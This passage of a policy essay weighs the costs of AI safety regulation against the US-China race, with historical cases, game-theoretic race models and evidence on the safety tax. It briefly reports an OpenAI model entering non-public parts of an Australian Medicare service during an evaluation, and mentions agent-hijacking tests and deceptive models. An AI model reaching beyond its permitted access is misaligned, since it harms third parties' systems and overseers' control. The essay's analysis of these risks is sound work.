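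All of these people still answered to NASA or worked under contract to it. Congress wanted a check of its own, so in August 1967, less than seven months after the fire, it passed a law creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The panel was to review the safety studies and plans that NASA referred to it and advise on hazards and standards. NASA's *Background* describes it as the first independent body in the agency's history to review safety continuously. Its independence is limited because NASA's administrator appoints its members, as PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §31101* sets out. The panel can't stop a launch, but it reports to Congress as well as to NASA, so the agency can't easily suppress its advice.

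When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the Phillips review in February 1967, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. Congress eventually got it from an unofficial source. Mondale accused the agency of deliberately misleading the committee and of "solicitous concern for corporate sensitivities". NASA had hidden the review to protect its relationship with a contractor, and there is no sign that it did so for fear of helping the Soviet Union.

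The committee accepted NASA's evidence that the problems in the Phillips review had not caused the fire. It wrote that safety must come first "even at the expense of target dates". But it also defended having a target date, arguing that a programme without one would take ever more time and money. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy added that a landing in the 1970s would not be a disaster.

Apollo's first crew flew on 11 October 1968 (American Spacecraft, *The Apollo Spacecraft*), more than 20 months after the fire. NASA kept flying rockets without crews during that gap, so the programme as a whole lost less time than that. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. In May 1967 NASA put the extra cost at $472 million, about 2% of the total. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, records that attention to crew safety and the pace of work increased after the fire.

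Spending on the race also built much of the expertise that made this recovery possible. Phillips had managed Minuteman before he came to NASA, and many of the engineers and companies that had worked on system safety for missiles now did the same for spacecraft. Leveson adds that NASA later let many of these practices lapse during years when it had no major new crewed spacecraft to develop. Some of NASA's best safety work therefore depended on the same political urgency that had made the schedule so tight.

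### Two Soviet disasters

While Americans worried about a huge Soviet missile force, the Soviet Union was rushing to build one. On 24 October 1960 its new ICBM, the R-16, exploded on the launch pad at Baikonur before its first flight. Engineers had fuelled the missile and then found faults. Draining it would have taken weeks, so they repaired it on the pad with the tanks full. A device in the control system was in the wrong position and started the second-stage engine directly above the first stage's fuel. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, was sitting nearby and died. Counts of the dead range from 74 to more than 120.

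Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, led a secret inquiry that faulted the managers for overconfidence, hasty decisions and letting too many people stay near the missile. Survivors also recalled political pressure to launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, but this is less well documented than the inquiry's findings, and historians know of it mainly through memoirs. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the public did not learn the truth until 1989. The R-16 flew about three months after the explosion.

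On 10 April 1967 NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster* reported that the United States might have lost first place in the race to the Moon because of defects in Apollo. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had also failed seriously in all three of its tests without a crew. The Soviet Union still launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One of the spacecraft's two solar panels failed to open, and controllers brought him back early. The main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve became tangled, and the crash killed him.

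When Soyuz 1 launched in April 1967, the Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, May Day was a week away, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution fell that November, so a political motive is plausible. The best evidence from the time is the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts. He doubted that the mission would fully succeed but saw no strong reason to oppose the launch. A more dramatic and often repeated story, that engineers listed 203 faults and Gagarin tried to get the list to Brezhnev, rests on what a former KGB officer said decades later, and historians of Soviet spaceflight distrust it.

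The commissions that approved Soviet launches consisted of designers, officers and officials, most of whom wanted the launch to go ahead. No outside body could demand their documents. Soviet engineers still stopped flying crews after Soyuz 1, ran more tests, and waited 18 months before trying again, almost as long as NASA did. The accident itself seems to have caused the pause, which didn't require an independent overseer.

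### What it took to get an independent panel

A fatal accident was not enough to produce an independent safety body. The Soviet Union had two disasters and created none, and the deaths at Searcy did not lead Congress to create an outside panel to oversee missiles. Apollo got one because the deaths were public, Congress controlled the money, and senators had caught NASA hiding something. Congress also acted before anybody had died, in 1957, when it gave the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers legal status. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had pushed for that change, later chaired the committee that investigated Apollo, and both times he had leverage and a reason to distrust the agency involved. The agency running the race did not ask for an independent overseer in any of these cases, though there are only a few of them.

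A statute kept the Apollo panel in existence but did not ensure that it stayed effective. In February 2003, long after the race to the Moon had ended, the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing seven astronauts. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reports that the accident investigators criticised the panel as ineffective and that all nine members resigned. According to Flight International, NASA then appointed nine new members, none of whom had ever worked for the agency.

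## Would more safety work cost a country its lead?

NASA stopped flying crews for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and Americans still reached the Moon first. No AI company could stop for that long and expect to stay ahead, because leads in AI last months. Whether a safeguard would make a country lose its lead depends on how far behind the rival is and on the safety tax, the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. Politicians who use the race argument seldom estimate the rival's distance or the safety tax.

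### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

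A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds the other winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than d below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower has two options:

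- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI then works with a probability of just under s − d, so that is roughly what it expects to get.
- It can let the leader win, and expect s × (1 − e).

The follower holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win, so it sets s to d/e, or to 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, its safety is 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.36 from losing. When the leader chooses 0.5, the follower would expect about 0.3 whether it won or lost, so it has nothing to gain from reducing its safety to win.

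Race rhetoric could plausibly raise enmity by portraying a rival's victory as terrible. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects how safe the leader is. In their model, a speech in Washington therefore makes the leading American developer less safe only if it makes people in Beijing more afraid of an American victory. In reality, American officials may also cut safeguards because they believe the speech.

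More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that find they are close together cut their precautions sharply. This suggests a possible drawback to the US centre's published comparisons of Chinese and American models.

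### Adding a law to the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but a legal minimum for safety is easy to add. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without any law.

If a law requires a safety level of 0.7 from the leader alone, the follower can win with a level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff is about 0.5 from winning and only 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6) from letting the leader win, so it overtakes. The regulated country loses its lead and the winning AI is about as dangerous as it would have been without the law, so the race argument against regulation is correct in this case.

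If the same law binds both teams, the follower can't set its safety level below 0.7. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it can raise its own safety level to 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster then falls from 50% to 10%.

A very strict law that applies only to the leader can let the follower win and still make the winning AI safer than it would be with no law. If the minimum is 0.9, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.7. A third country that didn't care who won might prefer this outcome, but the leader would not, since it values the outcome at 0.42 and would have got 0.5 without the law.

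The United States also has several leading developers, and they compete with one another at least as closely as with anyone in China. Suppose the second American company is only 0.05 behind the first, the best Chinese developer is 0.2 behind, and enmity between all of them is 0.4. Competition between the American companies then pushes the leader's safety down to 0.125. An American law that requires 0.5 from both companies raises the leader's safety to 0.5, and the Chinese developer still gains nothing by undercutting the leader on safety. A domestic law can therefore make the race much safer without giving up the lead, as long as it doesn't require so much safety that the Chinese developer could gain by undercutting.

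All of these results assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduced capability by half a unit, a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.4 would be enough for complete safety. The model can't show how large the real reduction is.

### When states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about races between states, changes several assumptions of the older model. In that model, each team makes a single choice and its capability never changes. Here, two states learn over time, partly by luck, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting has a benefit because a state that fully understands the technology can use it without causing a disaster. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer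 a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues find that whether a longer lead allows more safety depends on the follower, whereas in the older model it always does. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower won't risk deploying something it doesn't understand, and the danger grows if it catches up. But if hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may take that risk because it has no other chance to win, and the danger falls if it catches up. The United States and China could fit the second case, and then a longer American lead would not necessarily make the world safer.

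Safety research can also increase the danger. If a weapon has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, two rival states might both be afraid to use it. If engineers reduce the chance to 15%, both might decide it is worth the risk, and the research will have created a new danger. Further improvements eventually reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues expect this problem to be smaller between bitter enemies, who would have been more willing to use the riskier version. The problem also applies less to testing than to research that makes models safer, since discovering that a model is dangerous gives its developer a reason to hold back.

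### What safety training does to a model's ability

Researchers have measured one part of the safety tax fairly directly, by testing a model's abilities before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers trained their main model, which had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two different sets of examples. Responses in the first set, DirectRefusal, contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in the second, SafeChain, contain long reasoning that leads to a safe answer.

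| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but lowered its score below the 40.8% that the ordinary model had achieved before it was trained in reasoning. An AI company whose model lost this much reasoning ability would fall a long way behind its competitors.

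But the loss depended heavily on the training examples. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to a model derived from DeepSeek's R1, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell by only one percentage point. They suspect the drop was small because SafeChain's examples also came from an R1 model, so they resembled what the model would have written itself. But the training made the model only a little safer. A third model lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

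DirectRefusal probably did so much damage because it taught the model to stop thinking early. A leading company would have little reason to train a reasoning model so crudely. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so in this experiment it reduced the model's ability but caused almost no delay.

Other researchers soon looked for ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while training the rest on safety. In November 2026 Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported a method that they say effectively eliminates the tax. It trains a model on safety and reasoning together. Each round of training produces one adjustment that would make the model safer, g, and another that would make it better at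 reasoning, r. If the two pull against each other, so that their product g·r is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g·r ÷ r·r) r

which removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. The mathematical guarantee is only approximate, because it ignores small errors that can add up over many rounds.

The results are much better than those of 2025. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while its average for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. That second average rose by half a point for a 14-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model lost six points on one of the two coding tests. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1 on 1,024 Huawei chips, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

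Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused about 5% of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. After safety training it refused 48%, or 22% when Sun and colleagues added training to correct this. Ordinary users make few requests like these, so they would notice a much smaller change. Still, a programmer who gets a refusal may switch to a competitor's model, and a test of mathematical ability would not measure that loss.

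Sun and several of his colleagues work at Zhejiang University in China, and others work at Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Their research is some evidence against the claim that only Western researchers spend time and computing power on safety, though it doesn't show that Chinese developers will use the method.

These experiments cover only training against harmful requests. Huang and colleagues even count a question about the Spanish word for an English obscenity as harmful. The results provide little evidence about what developers would have to give up to prevent a very capable model from deceiving them. Nobody has an established method for doing that, so how much they would eventually have to give up is unknown.

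### Safety methods that make products better

Some safety methods have made AI more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it to give answers people preferred. Safety researchers had developed much of this technique to make AI systems do what people want. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts less often and produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful.

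OpenAI's new training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, though mixing in some of the original training material recovered most of the loss. Customers still got a much better product, and the same basic method later helped make ChatGPT a success. A country whose companies had refused to spend time on that research would have fallen behind.

Resistance to attack can also be a selling point. Companies that let an AI agent read their email care whether a stranger's message can take control of the agent, so the US centre's hijacking tests gave them a commercial reason to choose an American model over DeepSeek's.

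Customers pay for safety when they would suffer from its absence. A bank suffers if an agent leaks its records, but it gains very little from a safeguard that stops somebody else from using the same model to design a virus. Developers are therefore likely to underinvest in protection against the largest disasters, even if many other safety methods pay for themselves.

### How long testing takes

The main drawback of pre-release evaluation for a developer is the time it takes, which has varied widely. OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. No competitor clearly matched the model for most of the following year, so OpenAI kept its lead despite the delay. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate its models.

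Government testers can work quickly too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Before that date, the British institute and the US centre finished the tests reported in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Even the compulsory hold on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026 ended within the month.

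Short tests cause less delay partly because they leave out work that would reveal more about a model. Testers often need time to learn how to get a new model to perform at its best, and a long task such as breaking into a realistic computer network can't be repeated many times in a week. A government that wants better tests could ask for more time before release, or for earlier access to unfinished versions, which wouldn't delay the release.

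Testing also delays a release more than it delays research. While outsiders examine a finished model, the company's engineers can use it themselves and work on the next one. The company loses some sales, and a rival has a few more weeks to release something comparable. But if the race is to build an extremely powerful system first, it depends on progress inside the laboratory, which a month of outside testing may barely affect.

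### What compliance costs

Money is a smaller problem than time for the largest developers. If American companies had to pay for an institute with the British one's budget of £66 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of private investment in American AI in 2024. Companies would also have to assign engineers to help the testers, and good engineers are harder to replace than money, but even several times £66 million would be a small share of the companies' spending.

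The calculation is different for smaller businesses. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000. Complying with the rules would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's cost. A company that had to set up a quality-management system from scratch would pay considerably more. The Commission was forecasting the costs of its own proposal, so its estimates may be too low.

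A 9% cost increase could matter a great deal to a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants, but it has little bearing on whether the United States stays ahead of China at the frontier, where a handful of companies spend billions. This is one reason the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds matter, since they reserve its heaviest duties for the developers that can most easily afford an auditor.

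### The evidence from environmental rules

Economists have debated regulation and competitiveness for decades, mostly in connection with pollution. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can cover part of the cost of complying or even exceed it. Economists now call this the Porter hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, Hitachi responded to a Japanese recycling law by redesigning its products to be faster to take apart, and its washing machines ended up with 16% fewer parts.

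The obvious objection is that a profitable company should have found such savings without a law. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers miss some savings because they have limited time and information. That is surely true of some managers, but we can't judge from success stories how often it happens, because they leave out companies that paid more and got nothing back.

In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the broader statistical evidence. They found that a country that moves ahead of others on environmental rules can lose trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses are small compared with the effects of factors such as transport costs and the quality of local workers. Regulation encourages companies to invent cleaner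 technology, but the benefits don't appear large enough to cover what the regulation costs them.

Their review deserves more weight than Porter and van der Linde's examples, because it covers many studies and includes the companies that lost out. It supports the claim that regulation usually costs a little, but not that it usually pays for itself.

Both works are about environmental rules, and it is unclear how well their findings apply to AI. A steel company that loses 1% of its productivity can recover over the next decade. If the first country to build a certain AI system gained a permanent advantage, a loss that looks trivial in trade statistics could decide the race. The finding about invention may apply better. A law that required safe models would give companies a reason to look for methods like the one in *SAVeR²*, so the safety tax might fall after the law took effect.

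### How far ahead is the United States?

Analysts usually express a lead in months by taking the best Chinese model's score and looking up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months throughout.

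In May 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Its estimate is more reliable than most because developers can train a model to do well on public tests, and two of the centre's nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen in advance.

In July, Kimi K3 cast doubt on the estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead that had reassured American policymakers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking based on users' votes, and that it cost 40% less. But the British institute and the US centre found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Users voting on everyday questions may not notice a difference that becomes obvious when a model has to break into a computer.

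*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives some details of the British institute's own comparison, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed most like an Anthropic model released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks with many steps. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if people think American models are well ahead, but he was reporting the institute's figures.

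The lead looks much smaller as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That is more than the 1.7% Abiri cites for February 2025, so if both figures come from the same ranking, the American lead had grown slightly. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% "the lowest on record", which doesn't fit either earlier figure unless the newspaper used a different measure. A lead of a few per cent on a user ranking also doesn't show how long it would take to catch up.

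Measuring the lead in months can also mislead, because the pace of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gap equals about seven months. But Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were eight points and only four months behind the best closed ones, which would imply progress of about 24 points a year. The period was short and the scores are uncertain, but if American progress is speeding up, the lead can shrink in months while the difference in ability stays the same.

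Together, the measurements from 2026 suggest a lead of roughly four to eight months. They compare released models, so they leave out anything the companies on either side have kept private.

The lead may have grown since then, for reasons unrelated to removing safeguards. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, was behind schedule with its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. A new American rule on 19 November also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access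 completely.

These are anonymous accounts of what might happen. If they are right, one kind of security work has helped American companies stay ahead, and closing a single loophole could slow a Chinese competitor by six months. Few of the safeguards that politicians complain about would slow an American company by nearly that much.

### Which safeguards would fit?

Some delays that governments have used or proposed fit easily inside a lead of four to eight months.

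| Safeguard | Delay to a release | With a lead of four to eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by a safety institute | Days to weeks | Fits easily |
| Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Fits |
| Emergency suspension under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 more | Fits inside eight months but not four |
| A security assessment as long as ERNIE Bot's | About six months | Could use up the whole lead |
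| A review as long as the one for a new American medicine | About ten months | Does not fit |

Most of what California's SB 53 requires would also fit within a country's lead, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident needn't delay a release. The FRONTIER Act's suspension is a special case, because releasing a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe would be a poor way to protect a lead.

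Safety work that takes less time than the lead still shortens it. A company that is five months ahead and waits one month is then four months ahead in the market, and anyone who thinks that month could be decisive will object to the delay. The table also assumes that Chinese developers keep moving at full speed, so it overstates how much of the lead safeguards would use up to the extent that China's own security assessments slow those developers.

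Whether delays add up matters even more. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and a rule holds back every new model for a month of testing. If the engineers keep working during the tests, every model comes out a month late, and the market lead falls to seven months and stays there. If the rule instead makes them stop all work for three months before each new generation, the lead falls to five months, then to two, and disappears during the third pause unless the rival pauses too.

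Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is closer to the second kind of rule. It would slow development less than a complete stop, because engineers could keep working with older models, but the delay would recur with each big advance.

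## What do changes at home do to the competition abroad?

If American developers wait at every big advance, the United States loses less ground if Chinese developers wait too. Whether they would depends partly on what Chinese officials expect American companies to do, and those officials can look for clues in how the US government treats the bodies that check those companies. Changes to a domestic safety institute could therefore affect a foreign government's decisions even if nobody intended that.

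The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself looks like a threat to another. The second state responds, and both may end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the best-known account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). For example, an American shield against Soviet missiles would have protected American cities but also weakened the Soviet Union's ability to strike back after an American attack. This gave Soviet planners a reason to build more missiles. The two countries agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

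Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets at least the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a spy break into them.

Two states can also both prefer restraint and still fail to get it. Suppose each government either holds its developers back or lets them race, and values the outcomes like this:

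| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If both sides hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth p + 1, so holding back is better only if p is above one half. If news from Washington cut Beijing's estimate of American restraint from 60% to 40%, Beijing would race, though it would still prefer that neither side did. But if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, Beijing would race whatever it expected, and what happened to an American safety institute would not affect its decision. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which case is closer to the truth.

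### From a weaker institute to a more worried rival

Cutting or moving a safety institute could worsen the dilemma only indirectly, because it is not a military step. The most obvious way is that a weaker institute can do less joint testing with other countries. When officials from two countries test the same model, each side learns how the other measures danger, and they could later base a limit on those measurements. But the US centre still tested Kimi K3 with the British institute in July 2026, and it stayed in the international network of institutes. China is not a member of that network, and it had no known joint testing programme with the US, so a weaker US centre could only have prevented US-China tests that might otherwise have begun.

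There is better evidence that the American government now publishes less. In June 2026 the White House stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, and the next ones to appear covered Chinese products. A Chinese official who reads them sees Washington looking for faults in Chinese AI but little sign that it does the same at home. It is conjecture that anyone in Beijing has drawn this conclusion. Chinese readers can still learn a lot about American models from the British institute and the companies' own safety documents.

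A weak institute may also have fewer officials who can talk to foreign counterparts. The Treasury led the talks with China in autumn 2026, after the centre lost two directors between April and July, but this is poor evidence that the centre's troubles kept it out of the talks. White House and State Department officials led the American side at the first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, even though the US AI Safety Institute had the administration's support at the time.

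Moving tests to a security agency raises a different worry, though this too is only an argument. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When its staff measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, they learn what criminals might do with it and what the United States could do. A Chinese analyst can't tell which purpose matters more, and might have worried less about the same test at a standards agency.

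All of these could lead Beijing to infer that Americans won't return any restraint it shows, though there is hardly any direct evidence that Beijing draws this inference. Even real American restraint can be hard to recognise from abroad. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June, so Chinese officials may have seen the move as one more attempt to keep technology away from foreigners.

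Public statements by Chinese officials and scholars mostly concern American policy as a whole. In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said that worsening relations between the two countries were making it harder to manage AI's risks. That July, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither was talking about a safety institute. Zhao's essay on the Chinese word *anquan* discusses Britain's renaming of its institute, but as a problem of translation.

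By September 2026 China was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). This suggests that China had not given up hope of American restraint, though diplomats have good reason to be polite around a summit.

### The state of the talks

The US and Chinese governments talked more about AI in 2026, in the same months that the US centre lost its directors and much of its freedom to publish, so the centre's weakening did not prevent dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

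On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

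Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 25 September 2026). The governments issued two parallel statements, which are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

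In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject. China already requires a security assessment before a chatbot's release, while American testing is voluntary, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask what the United States was offering to require.

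A week after the speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a threshold that uses it could cover a malfunction, a hostile hack or both.

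In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese government network instead, investigators in Beijing would have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers and might well have wrongly suspected American intelligence.

A hotline is useful in that situation only if Washington knows about the incident. The Australian government did not hear of the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age. No general federal law makes American developers report such incidents to Washington, and California's SB 53 sends reports to the state. The clearest way weak oversight at home could make relations with China more dangerous is by leaving officials unable to warn Beijing about an accident that a company hasn't disclosed.

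The next round of talks was due in November, but the governments had announced no date by the 17th, and it is unclear whether they met that month.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent's proposal, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can give a company some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

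Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Developers do often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing ones, so a company can breach its contract by distilling their models. The officials' defense does not settle whether the six companies had permission to use the technique on American models.

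The two countries also seem to disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily check, because the evidence is in American companies' private records of queries to their models and Chinese companies' private training data.

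If the American official is right, the race argument against safety testing is weaker. A rival that learns from American models has to wait until it can use them, so a month of testing before release also delays the rival's model. Blocking suspicious accounts would also protect the American lead far better than cutting a safety institute.

The dispute can still worsen the security dilemma. Americans who block accounts and tighten chip rules believe they are stopping theft, while Chinese companies that lose access may see an attempt to keep their country behind. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe this mistrust but also note that some experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. The accusation evidently didn't stop the September talks.

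### Plans to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research behind their successors. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown, but it is still awkward for politicians who oppose safeguards on behalf of American AI companies, because AI company employees signed the letter.

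Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

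1. Companies assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
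4. Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed training its next model from November to January.

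How far the wait sets the company back depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days causes a delay of W × (1 − 1/r) days. A 90-day wait therefore sets the company back 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 60 days if it makes research three times as fast. The delay is longest when AI is accelerating its own development fastest, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most necessary. If each generation's wait caused a 30-day delay and Chinese developers never waited, a four-month lead would last for four generations.

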